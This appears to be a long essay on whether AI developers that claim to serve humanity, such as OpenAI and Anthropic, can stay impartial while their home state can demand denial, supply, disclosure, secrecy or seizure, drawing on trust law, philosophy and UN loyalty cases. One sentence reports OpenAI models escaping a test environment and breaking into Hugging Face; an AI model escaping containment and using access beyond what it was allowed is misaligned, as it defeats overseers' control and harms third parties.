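# AI Stewards Between Their Home State and Humanity

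## What AI stewards promise humanity and what a home state can demand

An AI steward is an organisation that controls advanced AI and claims to hold it for the benefit of others or, in the strongest version of the claim, all of humanity. OpenAI and Anthropic, the developers of ChatGPT and Claude, both speak in these terms. A steward's home state is the country under whose law it is chartered and which can compel its officers. For both companies this is the United States, since they are chartered in Delaware and run their business from California. About 4 per cent of the world's people live in the United States, and the question is whether a steward can deal impartially with the other 96 per cent while it answers to one country's law.

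Much of the vocabulary comes from the law of trusts. A fiduciary, such as a guardian or company director, must act in another's interests and not their own. A trustee is a fiduciary who holds and manages property, either for a purpose or for the benefit of people called beneficiaries. A trustee with several beneficiaries owes them a duty of impartiality, which means giving due regard to each and favouring none unless the trust's terms give grounds for doing so.

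Suppose a grandmother leaves money in trust for the schooling of two grandchildren, Ada and Tomas. Ada is deaf and needs a school that costs $30,000 a year, while Tomas's school costs $5,000. A trustee who pays both bills spends six times as much on Ada, but he is still impartial, because the trust is for schooling and hers costs more. Giving each child $17,500 would be equal treatment, but it would leave Ada $12,500 short. If he paid Tomas extra because he plays golf with Tomas's father, he would breach his duty to be impartial. Now suppose the trustee's government forbids payments to Ada's school because it is in another country. The trustee bears Ada no ill will, but she loses her schooling for a reason that has no basis in the terms her grandmother set.

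An AI steward under orders from its home state is in that last position. Unequal access to its models does not by itself show partiality. A steward's mission justifies keeping a model that can help design pathogens away from all unvetted laboratories. But if the steward supplies a vetted laboratory in Boston and refuses an equally careful one in Nairobi, it needs a further justification, and an order from Washington explains the refusal without justifying it.

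### OpenAI's promise and who can enforce it

OpenAI made the strongest promise in its 2018 Charter, a page of principles that it still publishes: "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." It also promised to use any influence it gained over artificial general intelligence (AGI, autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work) for the benefit of all, and to avoid uses that harm humanity or unduly concentrate power.

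OpenAI has since reorganised itself around that sentence. It began as a nonprofit in 2015, added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 and restructured both in October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit is now the OpenAI Foundation, which appoints the directors of OpenAI Group and can replace them at any time. OpenAI Group is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter names a public benefit that the directors must weigh alongside stockholders' financial interests. When the restructuring closed, the Foundation held 26 per cent of the Group's equity, Microsoft roughly 27 per cent, and employees and other investors the rest. The Foundation and the Group have the same mission, to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity.

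Neither that account nor Altman's *Our principles* (2026) uses the word "fiduciary". In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive wrote that key decisions about AI need democratic processes and should not rest with AI labs alone. This is a humbler position than the Charter's, because a trustee for humanity decides on humanity's behalf, and Altman wants others to make at least some of the decisions.

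OpenAI's duty to humanity gets its legal force not from a statement on a website but from the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, which contains the mission, and from the terms that two state attorneys general demanded before they allowed the 2025 restructuring. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed, the nonprofit's directors owe fiduciary duties to the nonprofit, to the mission and to its "public beneficiaries", in accordance with Delaware law. Delaware's attorney general represents those beneficiaries, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identified them as "all of humanity". The law therefore recognizes a version of the duty to humanity, but a beneficiary such as a schoolteacher in Lagos ordinarily cannot sue to enforce it, because charity law leaves enforcement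 to the attorney general. Delaware, a state of about a million people, elects its attorney general.

The two officials won some firm conditions. On safety and security questions, the Group's directors may consider only the mission, and not stockholders' money "or any other interest". Read literally, that also excludes the national interest, though a legal order is a constraint on directors and hardly an "interest" for them to weigh. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the Musk v. Altman trial that it had formally asked for a delay twice and met no pushback, according to Not For Private Gain's *Sept. 2026 update* (2026), a review by critics of the restructuring. The same critics found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, and noted that OpenAI had never published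 its definition of a "safety and security" decision. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how far the committee's power extends.

Some conditions also tie OpenAI to California. In its agreement with the state, OpenAI agreed to keep both headquarters there, and it must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to move either one out. The parties recorded that the nonprofit's charitable assets in California "benefit the People of California". Disputes go to a court in San Francisco. On the day of the announcement, Senator Chris Coons of Delaware praised a settlement that left "a non-profit focusing on Americans' best interests" in control (Office of Senator Chris Coons, *Senator Coons statement on Delaware agreement with OpenAI*, 2025). His statement has no legal effect, but it shows how easily a friendly legislator can narrow the beneficiaries from humanity to Americans.

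### Anthropic's promise and who can enforce it

Anthropic has claimed less. It is also a Delaware public benefit corporation, and its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests against the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term good, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). This is a weaker duty than serving humanity as a trustee would. A trustee may not trade a beneficiary's interests against his own investors' returns, but the directors of a public benefit corporation regularly have to do something close to that.

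Under Delaware's statute, directors owe no duty to anyone on account of that person's interest in the public benefit. Only stockholders may sue to enforce the balancing requirement, and only if they hold at least 2 per cent of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. The rule covers both Anthropic and OpenAI Group, but OpenAI Group has a charity above it, overseen by an attorney general, and Anthropic has no equivalent.

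Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has five trustees with no financial stake in the company. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes them as having backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. They elect some of the company's directors through a special class of stock, Class T. The trustees hold that stock, not Claude itself, which belongs to the company. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explained that this is a "purpose trust", which the trustees manage to achieve a purpose and not for the benefit of particular people. Humanity is part of that purpose but has no standing as a beneficiary, so the trust's own terms, or a court, must provide someone else to enforce the trust.

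The power of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is in dispute. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, raised the concern that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish it. The company's filings for its stock market flotation in autumn 2026 show that its seven co-founders will together control one share carrying 50.1 per cent of the votes on key corporate matters, according to a Reuters report published in The Straits Times as *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reported that the Trust elects three of the seven directors, other stockholders elect three, and the Trust nominates the seventh, who needs the consent of a committee that the founders will probably control. After a close reading of the prospectus, the blogger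 thezvi concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

The safeguards at both companies are designed only to stop investors from pulling the steward away from its mission, and they don't address a government doing the same. Anthropic has at least acknowledged the subject. When it announced a new trustee, the Trust's chair, Neil Buddy Shah, said the Trust needs leaders who understand AI's part in the balance of power between nations. However, that understanding doesn't give the trustees the power to keep the company out of the contest between nations.

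### Five things a home state can demand

A state can order a steward to deny its technology to someone. Export controls and sanctions are the usual tools, and in American law they also apply inside the country. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national in California counts as an export to that person's home country. An order of June 2026 cut foreigners off from two Claude models until the Commerce Department lifted its limits late that month, according to *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, an article in the Greek outlet Newsbeast that cites Politico. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that future rules could stop it from serving customers linked to China, according to *The China Clause* (Zhou 2026). Denial harms foreigners, including those excluded only because of their nationality.

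A home state can also order a company to supply it. Governments mostly get what they want by buying it and writing their terms into the contract, but the US Defense Production Act of 1950 also allows the president to make a company accept defence orders and fill them before anyone else's. Because computing power is scarce, other customers at home and abroad then wait longer. The greater harm falls on the people against whom the state uses the system, who are mostly foreigners when the buyer is a military. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose whether its Safety and Security Committee reviewed the terms of its contract with the Pentagon. The strict mission-only rule applies to such a sale only if the sale falls under "safety and security".

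Surveillance law compels a steward to disclose information. Section 702, which Congress added to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act in 2008, let the intelligence agencies obtain foreigners' messages from American communications companies but barred them from targeting Americans. Other states make comparable demands, as China does under its intelligence law. Because people confide a great deal in chatbots, such a demand could expose more private information when made of an AI steward than it did when made of a telephone company. Users abroad have the least legal protection.

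Often the state will also require the company to keep silent. The FBI can issue a national security letter, a demand for customer records that needs no judge's approval, and forbid the recipient to reveal it. Only the recipient is in a position to challenge the gag in court, because the customer does not know about it. This secrecy harms every beneficiary, including citizens, because a trustee who cannot say what he has done with the property cannot give an honest account of it. It also makes the other demands harder to resist, because people cannot protest against orders they have not heard of.

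Finally, a state can take over the developer. President Wilson seized control of the American railways in December 1917, and the government ran them until 1920. Truman tried to seize the steel mills in 1952, but the Supreme Court stopped him because no statute allowed it, so a president who wanted to requisition an AI developer would probably need authorization from Congress. After a takeover, citizens of the home state could still vote on who ran the system, but everyone else would lose the steward's promise to humanity, which was the only promise anyone had made to them.

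The categories overlap. In 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a supply statute, to require developers to disclose information about the training of their most powerful models. A government can also get a good deal done without an order, because a company that fears the consequences may comply before anyone asks. In the same prospectus, Newsbeast reported, Anthropic listed investigations, selective enforcement, unfavourable treatment in procurement and visa decisions affecting its staff among the possible consequences of its public positions. The Pentagon also appears among its risk factors, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

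### The state as check and as threat

The AI companies' record suggests that humanity benefits from state oversight of them. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, and according to Not For Private Gain the company took a week to realise that its own models were responsible. Anthropic tells investors, as Nolan reported, that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and seven people hold just over half of the votes. No public, American or foreign, elected those seven or can remove them. The firmest limits on OpenAI's directors exist because two state officials insisted on them, and a California statute exposes the company to penalties if it breaks its own published safety framework. Someone in Jakarta benefits from those rules as much as a Californian does. Without state oversight,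 private stewards would be accountable to their founders and, to a small extent, to their customers.

The problem is that American officials answer to American voters and courts, and a politician who sacrifices foreigners' access for a small domestic gain will rarely lose an election over it. Denial and disclosure therefore favor the home state almost by design. Defenders of the state can rightly reply that some denial orders keep dangerous systems from people who would misuse them, and that an impartial steward would have refused those customers anyway. This suggests a test for denial orders: would the steward have refused without the order, and would it refuse a customer at home who posed the same risk? An order to halt an unsafe model passes easily. A ban based on nationality is much less likely to pass, though the government may hold secret evidence that would justify it, and the steward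 may be unable to judge.

The officials who can enforce OpenAI's promise work for Delaware and California, but most of the demands come from the federal government, whose law overrides state law where the two conflict. A state attorney general can sue a federal agency that exceeds its powers, as attorneys general of both parties often do. But an attorney general representing "all of humanity" could not enforce the promise against a lawful export order.

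## Whether an institution may favour its own country's people

A steward might turn foreigners away without being ordered to, because it believes it owes more to the people of its own country. Many people believe this about themselves as citizens. Philosophers call such a duty associative, meaning that a person owes it to others because they share a relationship, such as citizenship. The rival view, cosmopolitan impartiality, is that each person's interests count equally, whatever their nationality. Both sides argue mostly about citizens and states, so their arguments may not apply to a company.

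Suppose a steward has built a tool that finds and repairs weaknesses in computer systems, and can admit 100 organisations this month. Fifty organisations apply from home and 450 from abroad, and all have equal need. The case is not far-fetched, since US organisations were the first to get Mythos 5 back after the June 2026 order. Here are three ways to share out the places:

| Rule | Home places | Foreign places | Home applicant's chance | Foreign applicant's chance |
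|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 10 | 90 | 20% | 20% |
| Double weight for compatriots | 18 | 82 | 36% | 18% |
| Strict home priority | 50 | 50 | 100% | 11% |

Suppose each home applicant has weight *w*, each foreign applicant has weight 1, and the steward divides the places between the two groups in proportion to their total weight. Home applicants then get 100*w*/(*w* + 9) places. A weight of two gives them about 18, and *w* has to be nine for all 50 of them to get in. The view that compatriots count for somewhat more therefore falls far short of justifying strict priority. Under strict priority, 100 home applicants would take every place, however many foreigners applied and however badly they needed the tool.

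### Duties between fellow citizens

The American philosopher Samuel Scheffler defended associative duties in *Boundaries and Allegiances* (2001). He argued that valuing a relationship for its own sake partly means seeing it as a reason to do things for the other person. A man who claims to value his friendship with Ana, but sees no more reason to help her than to help a stranger, does not really value it. Scheffler thought the same holds for membership of groups, including nations.

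Scheffler also stated the main objection himself. When members of a rich group acquire duties to one another, they benefit from belonging to the group and again from having first claim on each other's help, while outsiders get lower priority. He replied that people have good reason to care about both equality and their particular relationships, and that neither concern cancels the other. This reply is honest, but it gives no method for dividing 100 places.

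David Miller, a British political theorist, applied the idea to nations in *On Nationality* (1995). He argued that a shared history, a public culture and a belief that they belong together make compatriots a community whose members owe each other special help. Goodin (1988), in *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?*, objected to an earlier version of the argument. He agreed that institutions should respect national feelings if people have them, but said Miller had given no reason why people must have them or why they shouldn't extend them to the whole world. Miller later replied, partly on practical grounds, that people will make sacrifices for social justice and democracy only among those they identify with. He also held that national loyalty may not override anyone's basic rights.

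If a government were distributing the security tool, either philosopher could support something like the double weight, though neither has an argument for exactly double. Miller would have to give the home country less priority if foreign hospitals needed the tool to keep treating patients. Neither argument applies easily to a company, because a corporation has no personal attachment to a country and values nothing for its own sake. Its employees may have such attachments, but whether they may act on them through the company's product is a separate question.

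Thomas Nagel and Michael Blake gave a reason for favouring compatriots that does not depend on feelings. Nagel (2005), in *The Problem of Global Justice*, argued that citizens are subject to their state's coercive laws and, at least nominally, make those laws together. They therefore owe one another a justification for large inequalities the laws produce. They owe foreigners humanitarian help and respect for basic rights, but not equal shares. Blake (2001), in *Distributive justice, state coercion, and autonomy*, started from the equal moral worth of everyone and reached a similar conclusion. On his view, concern about who has more than whom makes sense only among people subject to the same state's coercion.

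Nagel's critics pointed out that, oddly, his account implies that a tyrant who rules by force and never pretends to speak for his subjects would owe them less justice than a democrat does. Nagel replied by reading "in their name" broadly, to cover any regime that claims obedience as its right. A problem for Blake's account is that states coerce foreigners too. Abizadeh (2010), in *Democratic Legitimacy and State Coercion*, argued that foreigners are subject to a country's border controls and so have a right to take part in deciding them. Miller answered that a closed border only prevents people from doing one thing and leaves them free to do others, whereas coercion forces them into a particular course. That reply works better for a border than for an export ban on a product with no substitute, because a clinic that cannot buy the only tool of its kind has few other options.

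Even if Nagel and Blake are right, their arguments justify less than a defender of home priority needs. They are about how much people have relative to one another, and Nagel holds that humanitarian duties apply everywhere. A public agency could cite them to justify giving home applicants all 50 places if the tool were a convenience, but not if it protected people's lives. A company can't cite them at all, because it doesn't tax or imprison anyone in Boston, and any power it has over its users there it also has over its users in Nairobi.

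### The case for counting everyone equally

John Rawls had argued that inequalities within a society must benefit its worst-off members. In *Political Theory and International Relations* (1979), Charles Beitz made the influential cosmopolitan argument that this principle should apply globally, because trade and investment had turned the world into a scheme of cooperation as well. Critics objected that dependence is not cooperation, and that many poor people hardly take part in world trade. In 1983 Beitz gave up the premise about cooperation and argued instead that people everywhere have the same moral capacities, which is enough to bring them within the scope of justice.

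In *World Poverty and Human Rights* (2002), the German philosopher Thomas Pogge argued that citizens of rich countries, besides failing to help the poor, help impose institutional rules that foreseeably keep them poor. He accepted that people may do more for those close to them, as long as this does not reduce the minimum they owe everyone else. The usual objection to his causal claim is that poverty has mostly domestic causes, such as corrupt governments. Pogge replied that international rules help corrupt governments survive by letting whoever holds power sell a country's resources and borrow in its name.

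The more general complaint against impartiality is that it is inhuman. William Godwin, an eighteenth-century radical, imagined a man who can rescue either a great public benefactor or his own mother from a fire, an example that Goodin retells. Godwin chose the benefactor and asked what magic there was in the word "my". Few readers have agreed with him. But the example concerns a son, and nobody thinks that a fire brigade should rescue firefighters' mothers first. People accept partiality in private life partly because they expect public services to be impartial. So the strongest objection to cosmopolitanism as a guide for individuals is a weak objection to it as a guide for institutions. If need is equal on all sides, cosmopolitan impartiality supports the proportional rule and 10 home places for the steward's case.

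### Goodin's lifeguards

Robert Goodin, an American political theorist, tried to explain duties to compatriots without treating compatriots as special. He began by observing that international law often requires states to treat foreigners *better* than citizens. A government may conscript its citizens but not foreigners, and it may let factory fumes harm people at home but not across the border. When Goodin wrote, American law capped a nuclear operator's liability at $560 million, but international law would not have recognised that cap if the Fermi reactor in Detroit had contaminated Canada. If citizenship made every duty stronger, harming a compatriot ought to be worse than harming a foreigner.

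One explanation for why a state may favour its own people is that it is a mutual-benefit society, whose members accept burdens in return for benefits. Goodin thought two groups were counterexamples. Guest workers contribute for years and still lack many of the benefits. People born with severe disabilities may never be net contributors, yet hardly anyone thinks a state should cast them out.

Goodin argued instead that duties to compatriots are general duties that have been divided up. If a hundred people on a beach all swim out to save one drowning man, several may drown, so beaches have a lifeguard. A hospital assigns each patient a doctor because it would be worse for everyone if every doctor spent a few minutes on every patient. The lifeguard doesn't think her swimmers matter more than other swimmers. Citizenship likewise assigns each person a state to protect them.

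Miller objected that this arrangement makes the badly off responsible for the badly off and the well off for the well off. Goodin agreed, but thought this counted against existing borders, not his theory, because whoever assigns a job should supply the means to do it. Another objection is that appointing a lifeguard gives everyone else an excuse not to help. Goodin answered that others have a back-up duty when the lifeguard fails.

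How Goodin's argument applies to the 100 places depends on who else supplies the tool. If the home state relies on the steward to protect its organisations, and every foreign applicant has an equally good provider at home, the argument supports strict priority for the home state's organisations. The steward serves its 50 home organisations first, and the remaining 50 places are extra help for foreign applicants, whose own providers already look after them.

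Suppose that 360 of the 450 foreign applicants come from states with no provider of their own. Goodin compared people without a protector to a hospital patient who has been left off every doctor's list by a clerical error and is therefore the responsibility of all the doctors. He wrote that it would be wrong for any state to press its own citizens' claims strongly to the disadvantage of people with no advocate. The institution therefore cannot defend giving its own country's applicants strict priority in this case.

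He gave no formula for its replacement, but his premises suggest one. The 90 foreign applicants with providers can go to them. That leaves 50 home applicants and 360 unprotected ones with equal claims on 100 places, so about 12 home applicants would get places. If this steward shared the unprotected applicants with two equally capable providers, it would have 120 of them to consider along with its own 50, and about 29 home applicants would get places. If the other two providers refused to help, the back-up duty would reduce that number to 12 again. On this view, a home hospital's chances depend less on its nationality than on how well other countries' hospitals are served. Fewer than 12 home applicants would get places if they could buy a similar tool from a domestic competitor.

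Few countries have a developer of advanced AI, so the second version is closer to the present world. A prior question is who appointed the steward to protect anyone. A government could appoint it by statute or contract to protect the country's organisations, and a group of states might appoint it to protect a wider public if they had the legitimacy. Without an appointment, a company is like one strong swimmer among others on the beach. If it announces that it will protect everyone, it can't then say that it meant only people from its own country.

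### States as trustees of humanity

Some theorists argue that even states have duties to foreigners. If they are right, a company that claims to serve humanity can hardly owe foreigners less than a state does.

In "The Internal Legitimacy of Humanitarian Intervention" (1999), the American philosopher Allen Buchanan argued against the idea that a state is merely an association for its citizens' advantage, with the government as their agent. On that view, officials who spend money on foreigners are like a lawyer who gives away a client's savings. Buchanan argued that the view undermines itself, since its defenders usually say that states must respect their citizens' rights because citizens are persons, and foreigners are persons too. He concluded that citizens have some duty to help others gain the protection of just institutions, and that acting through a government does not release them from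 it.

The main objection is that voters never authorised their officials to do good abroad. Buchanan replied that officials may put citizens first, but that their job is not only to serve citizens. He would reject strict priority for citizens if its only justification were that the state exists for them. Even if that justification were sound, it would give a company little reason to favour Americans, because the company would exist for its shareholders, who may live anywhere.

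The Israeli jurist Eyal Benvenisti gave the idea of trusteeship a legal form. His *Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity* (2013) compares a modern state to the owner of a small apartment in a crowded high-rise, where two hundred families have no other home. In his summary for an *AJIL Symposium* (2013), he gave three grounds for duties to outsiders. First, when other countries' decisions shape people's lives, self-determination at home no longer gives them control over those lives. Second, governments must recognise everyone's equal worth and so must justify treating foreigners differently. Third, the earth belongs to everyone, so each state must explain its exclusive use of part of it.

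The duties Benvenisti derived are modest. A state must consider foreigners' interests, give those it affects a voice, and accommodate them when doing so is no burden to it, or even when it is some burden in a catastrophe. It may still have good reasons to put its citizens first. A fair procedure for allocating the 100 places would therefore matter more than how many went to home applicants. He could accept 18 home places and perhaps even 50, provided that the provider heard the foreign applicants and gave them reasons. But if the limit of 100 were arbitrary and admitting another foreign hospital would be no burden, the provider should admit it.

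This argument fits an AI company well because it starts from power over people who have no say, and because citizens have a weaker claim to priority from a company they did not elect. In *Trustees of Humanity* (2026), Benvenisti notes that the International Court of Justice's 2025 advisory opinion on climate change uses the phrase "trustees of humanity", and he sees this as support for the theory. However, the court was discussing fairness between generations, and Benvenisti has a stake in the theory.

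The most serious objection to the idea is its history. Emer de Vattel, an eighteenth-century jurist, wrote that the earth belongs to mankind in general, and used this idea to justify Europeans taking land from people who, he claimed, did not need it. In *The Paradoxes of Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity* (2015), Benvenisti acknowledged this history but argued that it was a reason to keep the word "trustee". People appoint trustees when they cannot check on someone directly, he wrote, so a trustee is always under suspicion and must prove that he serves others. He considered "stewardship" a worse term because it lacks the bad reputation that puts people on their guard. This concern may also apply to AI companies that call themselves stewards.

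The law professors Evan Criddle and Evan Fox-Decent argued in *Fiduciaries of Humanity* (2016), and restated in *The Internal Morality of International Law* (2018), that international law lets states hold public power only if they use it in the name of, or on behalf of, everyone subject to it. By this test, a state may require health warnings on cigarette packets, even though they limit free expression, but it may not torture, because no one could torture a person on that person's behalf. The theory also gives states duties to foreigners who are refugees. States divide the earth's surface between them, so if all of them could turn a refugee away, she would be trespassing wherever she went. On this theory, states may therefore hold their territory only if together they protect refugees.

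In *Preface*, an introduction to a set of essays on the book, Mégret (2018) objected that fiduciaries usually owe exclusive loyalty, which a state cannot give both to its own people and to the world's. Mégret added that if a state owes foreigners only "due regard", nobody has said how much regard is due. Two other critics, Kimberley Trapp and Edmund Robinson, complained that the theory neglected the tension between a state's own security and the human rights of foreigners. Fox-Decent and Criddle answered them that international law already makes states balance duties to their own people against duties to foreigners, for example when they fight wars, detain suspects or admit refugees. Their answer suggests that states can balance these duties, but it does not establish how much regard foreigners are due. Mégret is less convincing about exclusive loyalty, because a trustee can owe loyalty to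 two beneficiaries at once, as the grandmother's trustee did to Ada and Tomas. But the grandmother wrote down what the money was for, and nobody has written such terms for states, so the theory gives no way to choose between 10 home places and 18. If a rejected applicant counts as subject to the steward's power at all, the steward does need, under the theory, a reason that it could offer on the applicant's behalf. The result of a fair lottery would be such a reason, but the applicant's being foreign would not.

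Mégret also imagined the beneficiary asking, "Who asked you to have fiduciary duties towards me?" A state can at least point to its own citizens' votes, but an AI company that appoints itself trustee for people in Jakarta has no similar answer. It would still have none if it favoured people from its own country.

### What a company could owe its compatriots

A company might still owe a special debt to its home country, most obviously because the state's police guard its offices and its courts enforce its contracts. But the company pays taxes and obeys the law in return, and foreign firms with offices in the same city get the same services. If gratitude creates a debt, the company also owes one to people in other countries. American AI companies, for example, depend on chips made in Taiwan with Dutch machines, and on text written by people all over the world.

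A subsidy is a better reason to favour home applicants because it can come with conditions. Suppose the government paid for a fifth of the tool's capacity on condition that home organisations use it. The steward should then reserve 20 of the 100 places for them. If it shared the other 80 proportionally among the remaining 30 home and 450 foreign applicants, another five would go to home applicants, making 25 in all. The extra places result from an agreement that a foreign government could also make. A subsidy without conditions gives the home state a much weaker claim, though a steward that hopes for another subsidy may treat the claim as stronger than it is.

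The citizenship of an institution's staff adds almost nothing to the case for favouring their compatriots. An engineer may owe her compatriots a great deal, and she can help them with her own time and money. But she may not help them by using a product that her employer holds for others, just as a judge may not decide her brother's case. If staff citizenship did create a duty to favour compatriots, a laboratory with staff from 30 countries would have 30 competing duties.

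Democratic authority is the most serious of the four grounds. When an elected legislature passes a law, a company normally has a duty to obey it, even if it disagrees. But this is a duty to comply with the law, not to prefer compatriots. It would be just as strong if the legislature ordered the company to serve foreign hospitals first, and it offers no guidance when the law doesn't address the question. A steward that follows a legal order to put its home country first should therefore say that it is obeying the law, and not present that priority as its own view of what humanity needs.

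An ordinary company is largely free to choose its customers within the law. If it declares that it holds its technology for all of humanity, it gives up the freedom to choose them by nationality. It must still meet its legal duties and earlier commitments to others, even where these favour its own country, and an honest trustee would disclose them when making the promise. OpenAI's agreement with California comes fairly close to such a disclosure, because it records both a mission to humanity and a benefit to Californians. Anthropic's weaker promise leaves it more room to favour profitable customers, but doesn't give it a reason to favour American ones.

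A trustee for humanity may nevertheless have good reasons to start at home. Its engineers may need to visit the first users, or it may understand the local power grid better than a foreign one. These reasons fall within the trust's terms if they are true, and one way to check is to see whether the trustee favours nearby foreign users over distant domestic ones. If a steward in San Francisco admits nearby hospitals first so that its engineers can reach them, it should admit hospitals in Vancouver before those in Miami.

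## Allegiance to a state as a conflict of duties: the United Nations loyalty cases

A steward that promises to serve humanity while obeying one country's law has what lawyers call a conflict of duties. This arises when a fiduciary acts for two people, his principals, whose interests diverge. The best-known English statement of the rules is Lord Justice Millett's in Bristol and West Building Society v Mothew (1996). Mr Mothew was a solicitor who acted both for a couple buying a house and for the building society lending them the money. He told the society that there would be no second mortgage, although the couple had arranged to secure a small bank debt on the house. When they stopped paying, the society accused him of disloyalty. Millett decided that an honest mistake was not disloyalty, and in explaining why, he set out what a fiduciary with two principals must do.

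A fiduciary needs informed consent from both principals before he acts for them if their interests might conflict. He must then serve each in good faith and not try to help one at the other's expense. He also must not hold back in serving one because he serves the other. For example, a solicitor who would normally ask a buyer awkward questions on a lender's behalf must still ask them when the buyer is also his client. If he can't do his duty to one principal without failing the other, he must stop acting for at least one of them, and preferably both.

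### Why a steward's conflict exists before any order

Humanity cannot give informed consent to a steward's conflict of duties. A user in Nairobi who accepts the terms of service may know the company is American, but she accepts only for herself. Delaware's attorney general, who represents OpenAI's beneficiaries, probably has the best claim to consent for everyone, but holds office in the steward's home country.

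The rule against holding back is harder to keep than good faith, since directors can obey an export order without wishing foreigners any harm. Suppose a steward's staff want to say publicly that a proposed export ban would needlessly cut off foreign hospitals. The company is bidding for a government contract, so its executives decide to keep quiet, though no official has asked them to. The hospitals lose an advocate, and they can't tell whether the executives kept quiet out of fear or because they agreed with the ban.

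Withdrawal is harder still. Mr Mothew could have stopped acting for one client, but a company cannot resign from its home state's jurisdiction. If it moves abroad, it acquires a new home state, and the old one keeps jurisdiction over any staff and computers left behind. The company can withdraw only by giving up its claim to act for humanity.

These difficulties make the conflict structural. Under Millett's first rule, a fiduciary who acts for two clients with potentially conflicting interests without the consent of both is in breach, even if neither suffers a loss. A steward that promises impartiality to the world therefore has a conflict as soon as it makes that promise.

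Millett's rules apply to a steward only by analogy, because a state is not a client. A company owes its state obedience, which is different from the "single-minded duty of loyalty" that Lord Justice Lewison endorsed as the hallmark of a fiduciary, according to Employment Cases Update's *Ranson v Customer Systems PLC* (2012). The trustees of a village hall must also obey their country's law, and nobody thinks this divides their loyalty. But governments rarely want a village hall for themselves, whereas they do want advanced AI and want to keep it from certain foreigners. A state can also punish a refusal, which a client cannot do. Whether a state's order excuses a trustee who fails his beneficiaries is a separate question of trust law.

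### How the UN Charter tried to remove the conflict

The founders of the United Nations tried to solve this problem for UN officials by treaty. Article 100 of the UN Charter forbids the Secretary-General and the staff to seek or receive instructions from any government. In return, every member state promises to respect the international character of their work and not to try to influence them, whereas no AI company has a comparable promise from its home state.

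In September 1948 militants in Jerusalem murdered the UN's mediator, Count Folke Bernadotte. The General Assembly then asked the International Court of Justice whether the UN could claim compensation from a state responsible for harm to a UN agent. The court said it could in *Reparation for Injuries Suffered in the Service of the United Nations* (1949). The Charter did not mention such a power, but the judges thought the UN could not do its work without it.

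The judges reasoned that people the UN sends into dangerous places need someone to take up their case if a government fails in its duty to protect them. Traditionally that would be their own state. But an official who depends on his state's protection has a reason to stay in its favour, which could compromise the independence that Article 100 requires. The UN must therefore be able to protect him itself, whether he comes from a powerful state, a weak one or none at all. It can even bring a claim against his own country, because the claim rests on his work for the UN, not his nationality. The judges agreed unanimously that the UN could claim for its own losses, and by eleven votes to four that it could claim for the victim's.

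The judges stopped short of treating UN service as a kind of citizenship, which they thought would strain the concept of allegiance. An American who joined the staff still owed the United States whatever other Americans owed it. The judges also accepted that officials would rely on the country they were in for immediate protection, such as policing. For an American at the New York headquarters, that country was his own, so he depended on it in the way the judges thought dangerous. An American AI company in San Francisco likewise depends on its own government for protection at home, and would also need its help if another state arrested its engineers.

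### The loyalty investigations of 1952 to 1955

In 1952 a federal grand jury in New York and a Senate subcommittee on internal security questioned American members of the UN staff about Communist ties. Some refused to answer, relying on the Fifth Amendment right not to incriminate themselves. Trygve Lie, the Norwegian Secretary-General, asked three jurists for advice and then dismissed staff who had refused to answer. Because Lie made the decisions himself, he could maintain that he had taken no instructions from Washington.

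On 9 January 1953, eleven days before he left office, President Truman issued *Executive Order 10422* (Truman Library), which set up a permanent system of loyalty checks on Americans at the UN. Under the order, the Secretary-General gave the US government the name of every American whom the UN employed or was considering. Investigators consulted police and intelligence files, schools and former employers, and the FBI fully investigated all internationally recruited staff. If an investigation found anything derogatory, a loyalty board decided whether there was "a reasonable doubt as to the loyalty of the person" to the US government. The Secretary of State sent the board's decision to the Secretary-General, who was free to ignore it.

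Truman cited the jurists' advice but applied a harsher standard. The jurists had told Lie not to employ an American if he had reasonable grounds to believe that the person had engaged, or was likely to engage, in espionage or subversion against the United States. Their standard requires some evidence against the person. Truman's standard, a "reasonable doubt" about loyalty, requires much less and in practice leaves the employee to dispel the suspicion. The board could consider even a "sympathetic association" with a group that the US Attorney General had listed as subversive. The government could also send the Secretary-General damaging information before the employee had a hearing.

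The order had a defensible purpose, since a spy in the Secretariat would betray the UN as well as the United States. Truman also acknowledged the Secretary-General's independence in the preamble. But this defence justifies screening for espionage much better than screening for political sympathies. The board was also wrong to ask whether an economist was loyal to one member, because an international employer needs to know whether she will serve all of them fairly. President Eisenhower amended the order in June 1953 to create a special board of at least three "impartial persons". The amended text, in the Office of the Federal Register's *Executive Order 10422* (1953), required all of them to be US government employees.

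### Who had to pay the dismissed staff

Many of the dismissed employees appealed to the UN Administrative Tribunal, which the General Assembly had created in 1949 to hear staff disputes. The Tribunal held that relying on a constitutional privilege was not serious misconduct under the staff rules. It awarded compensation in eleven cases, for which the Secretary-General requested $179,420. The Tribunal ordered some employees reinstated, but Lie's successor, Dag Hammarskjöld, declared this inadvisable, as its statute allowed, and they received money instead.

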